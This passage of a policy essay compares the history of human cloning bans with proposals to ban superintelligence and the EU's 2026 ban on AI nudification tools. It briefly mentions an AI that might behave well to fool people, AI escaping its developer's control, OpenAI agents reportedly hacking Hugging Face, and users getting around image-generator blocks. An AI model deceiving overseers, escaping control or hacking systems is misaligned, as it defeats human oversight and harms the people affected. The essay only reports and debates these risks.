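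Colbourn concedes a lot here, because his ban starts with a few large installations and ends by rationing personal computers, while the cloning laws never required fertility clinics to give up their microscopes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the same difficulty. Its proposed treaty would limit computing power and also prohibit some AI research, partly because consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if current trends continued. Even the first stage of Colbourn's plan would be harder now than in 2023, since far more people rely on AI services that run in large data centers.

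Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, made a similar objection in July 2026 in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). He argued that governments can't assume a large data center is for training AI, because it might be streaming movies or processing Amazon orders. He compared this to assuming that every speedboat off South America is carrying drugs. This is a good argument against relying on satellite pictures, but a weaker one against sending inspectors inside.

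Kaplan also said that no test separates superintelligent systems from current ones. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, had made the same point in a debate with Tegmark in late 2025. In that debate, Tegmark compared AI with new drugs, dangerous virus research and hydrogen bombs. Neither man mentioned cloning, although Tegmark had used that comparison elsewhere.

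Ball asked listeners to imagine a system that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and was better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought that it might be perfectly safe, but that a law against superintelligence could easily forbid it. Tegmark replied that the law wouldn't have to define superintelligence. It could list unacceptable harms, such as overthrowing the government, and make companies demonstrate to independent experts that a system would not cause them, much as drug companies must before selling a medicine.

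Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system and no longer a ban. He also doubted that it would stay confined to preventing catastrophes. Because AI affects so many industries, he expected people whose jobs or businesses were threatened by AI to use the licensing agency to block it. Tegmark's answer also moves away from the cloning precedent, because a cloning ban doesn't let someone win approval by presenting better safety data.

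Sanders and Casar's bill does define superintelligence, and critics have responded much as Ball predicted. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

Ball supported some restrictions. He said "bits" are very hard to regulate, so he would rather control the places where software meets the physical world. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is trying to build a pathogen. Tegmark asked why the government should restrict gain-of-function research on viruses but not what he called digital gain-of-function research, in which AI helps to build more powerful AI. He mentioned that the US government had restricted the virus research again. Barnett had listed the 2014 moratorium on this research among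 those that were soon lifted, so restrictions may return after a moratorium ends.

### Disgust and agreement about the danger

Barnett didn't think many people felt disgust at GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Colbourn said they might feel it once AI controlled robots that could do their jobs, perhaps in a year or two. Opposition to AI has grown since, but much of it is to superintelligence, which people have not yet seen.

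Tegmark told Ball that people signed the institute's statement for very different reasons. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried that losing control of AI would threaten national security. Others, from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, feared that workers would come to depend on handouts from the government or a technology company. Religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity, which was also UNESCO's objection to cloning. This makes Barnett's point about disgust weaker than it was in 2023. But AI has popular, useful versions that the public can get used to, which human cloning never had.

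Barnett's last reason was that the world would probably never agree that AI could end humanity, because the arguments are speculative and a dangerous AI might behave well in the short term to fool people. Colbourn called this "a massive problem" and compared it to asking for a global lockdown in December 2019, before people had started dying of Covid in large numbers. In *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, posted that October, he hoped researchers might prove that superintelligence is impossible to control, and that wide acceptance of such a proof could help secure a moratorium.

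Informed people still disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is. When the host of the 2025 debate asked for the probability that AI would cause an extinction-scale catastrophe, Ball said about 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments did nothing to regulate AI.

Politicians have moved somewhat closer to Tegmark. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on bills in the United States and Britain. More than 70 British lawmakers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the British bill, but Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government rejected the approach. *The Closing Window* (2026), like Aguirre, argues that lasting restraint needs international verification. Its reason is that a country that slows down alone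 risks falling behind its rivals.

Colbourn may have asked for more agreement than a ban needs. People who wanted to forbid cloning babies had many different reasons, so people who disagree about extinction might still agree to forbid superintelligence. But Ball suspected that many who signed the statement had much vaguer worries than Tegmark's and would want a law to cover those too. The UN's cloning treaty failed because of a similar disagreement about how much to forbid.

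## The case that only narrow uses of AI can be banned in this way

Forbidding less is one way to avoid the kind of dispute that blocked the UN's cloning treaty. People who take a middle position on the cloning precedent accept most of Barnett's objections to banning AGI, but think they barely apply to a ban on a single hated use of AI. Their model is a law that forbids reproductive cloning but not the technique behind it.

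The claim that only narrow uses of AI can be banned in this way is partly about what society gives up and partly about whether the ban would work. It is fairly easy to show that society gives up less under narrow bans, but harder to show that they work as well as the cloning bans seem to have done. The best test so far is the European Union's ban on nudification tools.

### When restricting a capability is worth the cost

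Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, reason most carefully about the downsides of restrictions, though their precedents are chemical and nuclear weapons, not cloning. They define misuse as using AI intentionally to achieve harmful outcomes. Someone obtains the necessary capabilities and misuses them, the harm reaches a victim, and society responds. Governments can intervene at any of these points. With fake nudes, for example, they could keep the tool off the market, make websites take the pictures down, or prosecute whoever made them.

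Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later interventions, because by then people know more about what happened. A question about how to hack a network might come from a criminal or from an engineer who is testing the network's defenses, and the company that built the model often can't tell which. If the company makes the model refuse, it stops both. Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and suggest estimating it by multiplying two ratios:

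- The Value Ratio is the number of misuses divided by the number of legitimate uses, times the average harm of a misuse divided by the average value of a use.
- The Targetedness Ratio is the percentage of misuses that a restriction catches divided by the percentage of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, times its average effect on the misuses divided by its average effect on the uses. (The paper's verbal definition turns this ratio upside down, but its formula has it this way around.)

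If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the value it destroys. Suppose an image editor has 1,000 legitimate uses for every misuse, and each misuse does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is 0.1. Banning the editor blocks all misuses and all legitimate uses, so the Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the product is 0.1. Society loses ten times what it gains. A filter that blocks half the misuses and 1% of the legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 50 and a product of 5. Suppose instead that an app has nine misuses for every legitimate use, with the same harm and benefit per use. Its Value Ratio is 900, and banning it is easily worthwhile.

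These numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce. Anderljung and Hazell ask for research to estimate them. The formula also leaves out the downsides of enforcing a restriction, including loss of privacy, although they mention such downsides elsewhere.

They conclude that restricting a capability is easier to justify when later interventions don't work well enough, the misuse does great harm, and the restriction leaves most legitimate uses alone. For example, they count DeepNude, an app that edited photographs to make people look naked, among "certain capabilities that we simply should prefer not to exist". They are more cautious about general image generators, where they expect filters to block many innocent requests while missing harmful ones. They put more hope in invisible watermarks that help websites recognize AI images.

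The term "restricting capabilities" covers much more than a capability ban. It includes filtering a model's output or checking who its users are, and neither stops a company from building the model.

Their reasoning also fits the history of cloning. A ban on reproductive cloning is well targeted because it blocks very little that scientists or patients value, while a ban on research cloning is less so because it blocks work that many governments wanted to protect.

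### How the EU came to ban nudification tools

Nudification apps had been spreading for years before the EU acted, and even children could use them. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, traces the ban to an initiative by members of the European Parliament. But Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, drew the most public attention. In early 2026 people used it to make sexual images of real people, including minors. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) puts the number in the thousands.

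In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a bill to simplify the AI Act and reduce the burden on companies. Parliament's negotiators secured the nudification ban as part of that bill, though the ban had nearly the opposite aim. They reached a provisional deal with the member states' governments on May 7, 2026, according to the PubAffairs Bruxelles report *AI Act*. Parliament approved the bill in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

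That vote doesn't measure support for the ban, because the same bill postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered it through Parliament, told businesses that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", and a few sentences later welcomed the ban on systems that generate child abuse material. This is good evidence for the middle position, because politicians who wanted less regulation of AI in general were willing to forbid one use of it.

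The EU legislated about as fast after Grok as European governments did after Dolly. But nudification tools already had millions of users by 2026, while no one was using cloning to have children in 1998.

### What the ban says

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council adds two prohibited practices to Article 5 of the AI Act. The nudification ban covers "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" depicting a person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities, unless there is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent from that person. The ban on child sexual abuse material has no exception for consent, but it does have one for people with a legal right to generate the material, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies.

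A provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market or into service, breaks these rules if it offers a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. It also breaks them if it offers a system for which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it. This second rule covers general-purpose chatbots like Grok, but it applies only if users can get the forbidden output without significant technical modification.

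The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and watching for abusive users. The safeguards have to match the state of the art but don't have to be perfect, and the provider must correct weaknesses that users find. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already block prompts for naked pictures of people, but that users can get around the blocks.

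Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Someone who makes landscapes with a badly protected image generator does nothing illegal, nor does someone who gets a nude by accident. The preamble also exempts cartoonish pictures, apps for trying on clothes that don't expose intimate parts, and edits that only brighten an existing nude.

It also states that the prohibition should not prevent providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate such images. A company may therefore build a model that can produce nude images of real people, as long as it adds safeguards before releasing the model. Similarly, countries that allow cloning only for research let scientists create cloned embryos but not implant them to start a pregnancy.

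The line between banned and permitted uses is less clear for AI than for cloning, because companies and regulators can argue for years about which safeguards are adequate. The ban is clearest for tools that exist only to make fake nude images of real people.

Open-weight models are another difficulty, because anyone can run them at home and remove their safeguards. According to Köver, a person who does this counts as the provider of a new system and is liable for it. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that holding original developers responsible for every possible misuse would cripple open research and leave the market to a few large corporations. The EU's approach avoids that, but authorities have to find whoever modified the model, and that person may be working alone at home.

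The maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover is also a weaker deterrent than it looks. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky explains, the limit is the lower of the two, and 7% of a year's turnover is less than a month's revenue. The maximum fine could deter X, but a small nudification website might treat its fine as a business expense. The regulation still leaves countries free to prosecute the same conduct under criminal law.

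### Early enforcement, and the older prohibitions

Several countries weren't ready to enforce the ban when it took effect on December 2. A week earlier, 81 members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission asking it to enforce the ban without waiting for complaints. Austria's Green party said in a press release about the letter that three countries still lacked a basis for enforcement (Grüne, 2026). The Brussels Times names them as Belgium, Austria and Croatia. Austria should have chosen an authority by August 2, 2025.

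On the first day of the EU ban on AI nudification apps, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It sent these requests under the Digital Services Act, an older law about online platforms. Under the AI Act itself, it published draft guidelines, which are open for public comment until January 8, 2027.

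Article 5 has prohibited other practices since February 2025. One is social scoring, in which an AI system rates people by their behavior or personal traits and the rating leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages. It is hard to tell whether companies obey these older prohibitions, because some countries lacked the national authorities that are supposed to enforce them. Germany's Federal Network Agency took on the job only in the summer of 2026, and Austria still had no authority in late November. An absence of fines in those countries wouldn't show that companies complied. The European Commission issued guidelines on the older prohibitions too, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

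### Nudification and the four conditions

Revulsion against nudification is strong. In *CSA partners from around the world join forces* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse imagery, joined other child protection groups in calling for a universal ban on nudification tools. More than 100 organizations and individuals supported the call. The groups argued that the tools have "no positive use case", which almost no one would say of AI in general. The forbidden act is also easy to name, at least when a tool has no other purpose.

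The comparison with cloning breaks down when it comes to demand. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the research organization Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found 181 websites where visitors could upload a photograph of a real person and get a nude version, sometimes for as little as $1. The sites had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had 9 million. These figures somewhat overstate the demand for nudification, because ISD included face-swapping sites and general image editors that lacked safeguards. But ISD also missed some tools, because it looked only at sites that ordinary search engines could find.

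The estimates of revenue are even further apart:

- Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, examined 85 websites that sell this service and estimated that the business was worth up to $36 million a year.
- Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) identified 135 phone apps with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue.

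The second figure is about a hundred times the first, but it covers every use of those apps. Many were video generators or photo editors that could also undress people, and most of their customers may never have used them for that. The $36 million is a better guide to what people pay for nudification, though it covers only websites and dates from 2025. Even that amount reflects far more demand than human cloning ever had.

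Buyers' motives also suggest that the demand will last. ISD found that people wanted these images partly for sexual gratification but more fundamentally to control or humiliate someone, usually a woman. Public disgust at the images may be part of the appeal for buyers who want to humiliate someone.

Mantzarlis found that Amazon or Cloudflare apparently provided hosting or delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and that 53 let users sign in through Google. A few large companies could therefore make it hard for most of these businesses to operate, but so far they have done this unevenly. *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that many of the ads came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect.

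Sellers of nudification apps can get around app store restrictions by disguising their products, which would be much harder for a cloning clinic. In March 2026 ISD could easily find nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores with common search terms, but by June the same searches no longer turned them up. In October the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores using accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. The stores blocked words like "nudify" and "undress", but the researchers also searched for phrases like "face swap" and "AI video generator" and were able to download dozens of apps on each account. Apps that the stores later removed kept working on the test phones. *A hidden network of nudifying tools* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported on hundreds of apps that hid explicit generators behind pet photo editors and language tutors.

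Nudification, the use of AI to undress people in photographs, provokes strong revulsion but is also in high demand, and revulsion alone has not stopped it. This suggests that low demand, and not only revulsion, did much to prevent human cloning. The comparison is imperfect because a would-be cloner needed help from people who could have refused in disgust, while someone can make these images at home without anyone's cooperation.

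### Whether earlier laws reduced the abuse

The EU's ban is too new to have measurable effects, but researchers have studied what happened in the United States. On April 28, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for such images, announced that it was closing because an important service provider had dropped it.

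In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether the law and the closure together reduced activity elsewhere. They counted weekly posts on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They estimated what would have happened without the two events by using the forums' sections for other kinds of pornography, weighted to match the earlier trend in the deepfake sections. After the events, posts of sexual deepfakes and requests for them rose above this estimate and stayed above it for a prolonged period. They also found no sign that the forums were taking images down.

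The study's results are discouraging for anyone who expects announcing a law to be enough to change behavior. But some of the increase probably came from people who had used MrDeepfakes, so the total number of deepfakes may not have risen. On one forum, the increase also began before the House vote. The American law forbids publishing the images, not selling the tools, so the study can't show that a ban on tools would fail.

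Australia offers some evidence about restricting tools. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, used existing codes and standards against a company whose nudification services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians, and the company blocked Australian users. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* reported that more services had left. A determined regulator can therefore drive out particular sellers even without a specific ban, which the Australian government had so far only said it intended to pass, but this evidence doesn't show how many of their customers stopped and how many went to another site. eSafety's statement that fewer schoolchildren would become victims was an expectation rather than a measured result.

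Offshore sellers are likely to be the main problem in Europe as well. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that about one in six of the women appeared in deepfake pornography or were associated with it in some way. The figure includes members whose names appeared on pages linking to a nudification tool, or in old search results for images that may never have existed. The sites were hosting manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to put duties on app stores, payment companies and hosts, because most of the harm comes from small sites that are often outside Europe.

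A nudification ban can be worth having even if it often fails, because each site that closes may spare some people. The EU's ban will probably work like fraud laws, which reduce fraud without ending it. That would be less than the cloning bans have achieved, so people who cite cloning in favor of narrow AI bans should not promise the same success.

### The risks that narrow bans leave alone

Campaigners against superintelligence can object that narrow bans don't address the danger that most concerns them. If Tegmark is right about that danger, a government could fully enforce every prohibition in Article 5 and still allow a company to build a system that ends human control. Narrow bans might even do harm by making the public think that politicians have dealt with AI.

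Part of the reply is that a narrow restriction can address a very grave risk. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who changed a drug discovery program in 2021 to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins in a few hours, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell would offer such programs only through an online service that withholds the most toxic results, with an approval process for scientists who need those results. They think it is probably even more important for custom chemical manufacturers to check what their customers are buying. Ball proposed the same kind of check for DNA. None of these measures would require anyone to stop developing drugs with AI.

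But this reply works only for harm that someone intends. Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse excludes accidents, and an AI's escape from the control of a well-meaning developer would be an accident. A law would have no particular use of the system to forbid, because the danger would come from having built it.

Defenders of the middle position can accept this. Their claim is about what the cloning bans are evidence for, and a larger risk doesn't make a broad ban easier to enforce. They also don't have to believe that every narrow ban will succeed. Talks on limiting autonomous weapons, a fairly specific use of AI, have largely stalled, for example. The Chemical Weapons Convention, another of Anderljung and Hazell's examples, is a better precedent for forbidding a capability outright, because it covers developing and possessing the weapons as well as using them.

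## The case that the cloning bans are a poor model for any law

Some critics think the cloning bans are bad laws even if they work, because legislators acted out of disgust, before they knew enough about cloning, and were too willing to forbid useful research as well. On this view, nobody should copy the bans, whether to stop nudification or superintelligence. Several AI experts make similar complaints about AI laws, but compare them to things other than cloning bans.

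### Disgust as a reason for law

Leon Kass's *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997) is the best-known defense of disgust as a guide to lawmaking. Kass, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, had been writing against human cloning since the 1960s. He concedes that revulsion "is not an argument" and that people have gotten over some of their old revulsions, but he thinks that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom people can't fully put into words. His example is incest between a father and a consenting daughter. He writes that no one can give an argument equal to the horror people feel at it, and that no one thinks the horror is suspect for that reason.

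Kass offers legislators no test for telling wise disgust from prejudice. Many white Americans once found interracial marriage repugnant, and some states outlawed it until 1967. The law professor Judith Daar gives examples from reproductive medicine in *The Prospect of Human Cloning* (2003). Critics called donor insemination "mechanical adultery" in the 1950s and condemned in vitro fertilization (IVF) in similar terms in the 1970s. By the time she wrote, the two methods accounted for about 60,000 births a year. Kass himself asked in the title of a 1971 article whether IVF amounted to unethical experiments on the unborn.

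Kass gives reasons besides disgust, however. He argues that parents would expect a clone to live up to the donor, and that companies would price embryos by the donor's merit. He also makes a more modest claim about disgust, that it justifies putting the burden of proof on supporters of cloning. He admits that a ban might be ineffective or mistaken, but says it would force supporters to show what great good could come only from cloning people. A legislator could accept this without thinking disgust infallible, though Kass leaves supporters little chance of succeeding, because he also wants cloning declared unethical in itself.

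The bans could be defended on safety grounds, without appealing to disgust. After Dolly, President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for advice. Its members disagreed about much of the ethics but agreed that cloning was too dangerous for the child. Its *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997) states that this danger might be enough to justify a prohibition, even if people had a fundamental right to try to reproduce this way. Daar calls safety perhaps the only legitimate reason for a ban. Most campaigners against superintelligence also argue from danger, so the criticism of disgust applies to them mainly when they try to create a taboo, as Tegmark and Colbourn do.

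### Laws written before the facts

Daar also complains that legislators were reacting to the prospect of human cloning. Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning research ten days after the news of Dolly, when nobody had tried the procedure on people. Daar thinks people judge a technology more favorably when they learn of its benefits first. The public first heard of IVF through reports that it had worked, whereas its introduction to human cloning was news of a cloned sheep and many warnings.

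State legislators often drafted their cloning bans poorly. Louisiana threatened cloners with up to ten years in prison and a $10 million fine. Its law defined cloning as moving the nucleus of a human cell into a human egg "from which the nucleus has been removed". Daar found two ways around this definition. Some researchers were already putting human DNA into cow eggs, and a Chinese team was removing the egg's own nucleus only after adding the new one. California, Michigan and Rhode Island used similar wording.

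Louisiana also exempted "scientific research" without defining it. Daar compares this with an Illinois law that forbade experiments on embryos but exempted IVF. Doctors couldn't tell whether they were still allowed to screen embryos for genetic disease, and a federal court struck the law down as too vague.

Better drafting can solve some of these problems. Canada's 2004 law, which The New Atlantis quotes, forbids creating a human clone "by using any technique" and defines a clone as an embryo whose full set of chromosomes comes from a single person, fetus or embryo. This wording covers the use of cow eggs and the Chinese method, but Canada's legislators had spent seven years considering the issue.

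Defenders of early bans usually answer the charge of haste by saying that a ban is easier to impose before an industry depends on the thing banned. Kass feared that companies would invest in collecting eggs and storing tissue before anyone could clone a person, and that the trade in embryos would then be "unstoppable". A ban in 1997 had few opponents with money at stake. Twenty years later, lawmakers might have had to consider clinics, patients and cloned children. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects and is hard to change by the time they know more.

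An early ban may do more harm than it appears to, because the people who would have benefited from the technology don't know who they are and can't object. This is only partly true of AI, because companies have already invested in trying to build superintelligence.

Critics of early laws also rely on predictions. Daar wrote in 2003 that human cloning was inevitable and that bans would do little except push researchers underground or abroad. More than two decades later, there is still no verified human clone. A legislator who delayed a ban because of her forecast would have been relying on a guess as much as one who voted for it.

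### Research that the bans would have stopped

Some American cloning bills would have banned much more than cloning babies. According to The New Atlantis, a 1998 Senate bill would have outlawed research for the purpose of "otherwise creating a human embryo", which would have severely limited IVF research. Bills the House passed in 2001 and 2003 would have ended research cloning. A narrower bill, to ban only putting a cloned embryo into a uterus, failed in the House in 2007, 204 to 213. Opponents called bills like this "clone-and-kill" laws, because a scientist who made a cloned embryo could only freeze it forever or destroy it.

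Kass explains why someone who mainly objects to cloned babies might still want to ban research cloning too. He accepts that research cloning could help treat leukemia or spinal injuries. He has serious reservations about creating any embryo for experiments, but no extra objection in principle when the embryo is a clone. He would ban research cloning because a law against only cloned babies would be hard to enforce. People could move frozen embryos around without detection, and sooner or later someone would implant one. He would therefore "build a fence around the law" by forbidding all cloned human embryos, while leaving scientists free to clone animals. Proposals to forbid some AI research in order to prevent superintelligence take the same approach.

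Daar worried that a restriction like this would drive scientists away. In 2001 the stem cell researcher Roger Pedersen left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge while Congress was debating a ban on both kinds of cloning. One departure is weak evidence of a brain drain, but it suggests that a bill can drive scientists away even if it never passes. Britain also forbade reproductive cloning, but its ban was narrower than the one Congress was debating. Daar expected even a narrow American ban to deter researchers, because the authorities would have to monitor laboratories to make sure no one implanted a cloned embryo.

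The broad bans probably set medicine back less than their critics feared. Scientists did not obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos until 2013, and by then they had known for several years how to make similar cells from ordinary skin. But legislators in 2001 could not have known this. They were prepared to give up research that many scientists thought would save lives, and they were lucky that another method came along.

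### Kaplan, LeCun and Marcus on AI

Governments banned human cloning before anyone had done it, so the subtitle of Jerry Kaplan's essay in Persuasion, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist", is wrong if taken literally. But lawmakers knew which steps to forbid because scientists had already cloned Dolly the sheep, whereas nobody knows exactly how to build superintelligence. Because no test identifies superintelligence, Kaplan thinks an effective ban would have to stop all advanced AI research and take today's leading systems off the market.

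Kaplan objects to how much a ban would forbid. He points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, and that a ban on such systems would prevent both. He would rather regulate what people do with AI, so his position is close to that of people who accept only application bans.

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC that human-level AI was like the turbojet in 1930. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought it was pointless to ask how to make it safe, because "Turbo-jets were not invented yet in 1930", as TechSpot quotes him. The same year he told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI then would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them, according to Gizmodo.

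This is a good argument against detailed safety rules, since no official in 1930 could have written a useful test for turbine blades, but it is a weaker argument against a ban. A government can forbid a machine without knowing how to make it safe, and campaigners want a ban on superintelligence because nobody knows how to make it safe. The comparison also assumes that people can learn from early failures, as engineers learned from jet crashes. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, rejects that assumption in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He thinks humanity would get no second chance to avoid extinction, so governments must act before superintelligence exists.

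LeCun disagrees with Browne more about danger than about timing. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is equally unworried by recent incidents, such as OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July. He blamed badly designed test environments and called the incidents "totally preventable". In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a system that could dominate humanity would not suddenly appear. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he added that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He also said that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. The software exception is awkward for him, because AI that writes good software can help build better AI.

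LeCun also objects to restrictions on existing AI. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reports that when the United States blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, he compared this to banning the printing press. He would therefore probably not support a ban even once superintelligence existed.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, is more open to restrictions. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the United States certainly needs an AI agency and may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years. But he opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad and would guarantee that the country falls behind. He also calls the bill naive about how hard AI's abilities are to measure, and fears that authoritarians could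 exploit this.

### Expiry dates, reviews and conditions for lifting a ban

Legislators can forbid something for now without claiming to know that it should stay forbidden. They have three main ways to do it:

- An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends the ban on a set day unless legislators renew it.
- A scheduled review makes experts or legislators reconsider the ban by a set date, but the ban continues if no one changes it.
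- Stated conditions keep the ban in force until someone shows that the conditions have been met.

In June 1997 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended a federal ban on attempts to create a child by nuclear transfer, to expire after three to five years. Before it expired, an expert body would report on the science and the ethics, and Congress would decide whether the country still needed the ban. "Time is an ally", the commission wrote, because experiments on animals would show whether cloning could be made safe while the public debated whether it was right. It also wanted the law "carefully written" to protect other research, including the cloning of animals and of human DNA.

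Clinton announced a bill as soon as he received the report (*Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, 1997), but Congress never passed it. A 1998 Senate bill by Dianne Feinstein would have expired after ten years, but later bills modeled on hers had no expiry date.

Opponents of cloning attacked the idea of a temporary ban from the start. The campaign group RAFI (later ETC Group) said that "a five year ban is no ban at all." It called the proposal a "placebo ban" that would calm the public while companies prepared to sell cloning, and would leave the hard decision to the next president. A week before the report, Kass had warned that a temporary moratorium would be a moral failure because the commission would be refusing to say whether cloning was wrong.

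California's 1997 moratorium on cloning was due to end on January 1, 2003, but in September 2002 the state made the ban on reproductive cloning permanent. RAFI had feared that opposition would fade, but it had not, and the deadline had forced legislators to reconsider the question. However, cloning was still dangerous in 2002, and no large industry was waiting for the ban to end. If a ban on superintelligence had an expiry date, AI companies could spend the years before it lobbying against renewal.

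In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences recommended a ban on cloning. Daar reports that it wanted the ban reconsidered within five years, but only if new evidence showed that cloning was likely to be safe and effective and a broad national debate suggested that the country should think again. The 2025 statement on superintelligence has almost the same two conditions, one scientific and one public.

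Marcus also prefers conditions and recommends a version by Aguirre. Under it, developers could build systems more capable, general and autonomous than today's only if they first showed an independent authority, "with high assurance", that people could keep the systems under control. Marcus likes this approach because it gives companies a reason to work on safety, whereas under the Sanders-Casar bill they could only wait for Congress to change its mind. But if no company can meet the standard, the ban is permanent in practice, which was Barnett's worry about an AI pause.

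Whether anyone can ever meet such conditions depends partly on what research the law allows in the meantime. The 1997 commission left scientists free to clone animals, so evidence about safety could accumulate during the ban. A law against all research into superhuman AI could prevent the experiments that might show whether such systems can be controlled. Legislators would have to decide which experiments could continue, perhaps on less capable models, and how far the results apply to a system no one has been allowed to build.

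## Did the bans keep human clones from being born?

Human clones might be absent because of the bans, but also because the procedure fails too often, because scientists and funders shunned it, or because almost nobody wanted a clone. These explanations can all be partly true, and they affect each other. People on both sides of the argument often take for granted that the bans had an effect.

### The United States as a test

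Some US states ban human cloning and others don't, but no one is known to have cloned a child in either group. Comparing them therefore can't show how many births the bans prevented. The absence of known births in states without bans does count against the idea that clones would quickly appear wherever cloning wasn't banned.

Even in states without bans, researchers had to deal with a federal regulator, the FDA. In its *Letter about Human Cloning* (October 1998), the FDA told the boards that review medical research that it had jurisdiction over attempts to create a human being by cloning, and that researchers had to file the same kind of application as for testing a new drug. The agency had no intention of approving one, according to Fox News' *FDA to Investigate Clonaid*, published after Clonaid announced its supposed cloned baby in 2002.

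In 2001 the FDA acted on its claim of authority, although The New Atlantis writes that the 1998 letter led to no follow-up action. Mark Hunt, a lawyer and former legislator in West Virginia, wanted to clone his son Andrew, who had died at ten months after heart surgery. Deseret News' *Former W. Va. legislator says he's dropped effort to clone dead son* reports that Hunt spent less than $500,000 on the attempt, including the lease of a laboratory. Brigitte Boisselier, the head of Clonaid, was to do the cloning. In March 2001 she told a congressional subcommittee that her American work was in a state without an anti-cloning law. According to the Washington Post (2001), she had not yet decided whether to accept the FDA's authority, which no court had tested.

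FDA officials inspected the laboratory, and Boisselier agreed not to attempt human cloning until it was clear whether the law allowed it. A federal grand jury in Syracuse, New York, was investigating the FDA's jurisdiction. Then Boisselier said on television that a cloned baby was six weeks away, and the FDA asked Hunt whether he had misled the agency. Hunt closed the laboratory, according to WWRN's *Lawyer severs ties with cloning group*.

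An agency with untested authority shut down the best-known American attempt within months, so the United States is a poor example of a country where anyone was free to clone. But the episode is weak evidence that the law prevented a birth, because by Hunt's account the attempt was still far from a human pregnancy. He said the staff had been checking whether his son's DNA was usable and fertilizing cow eggs in dishes.

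Clonaid moved to the Bahamas, and Panos Zavos, who ran a private fertility institute, had told the same subcommittee that he would clone a person within two years, somewhere the FDA had no authority. Neither produced a child whose DNA anyone could check. Since they failed even outside American jurisdiction, something besides American law must have stopped them.

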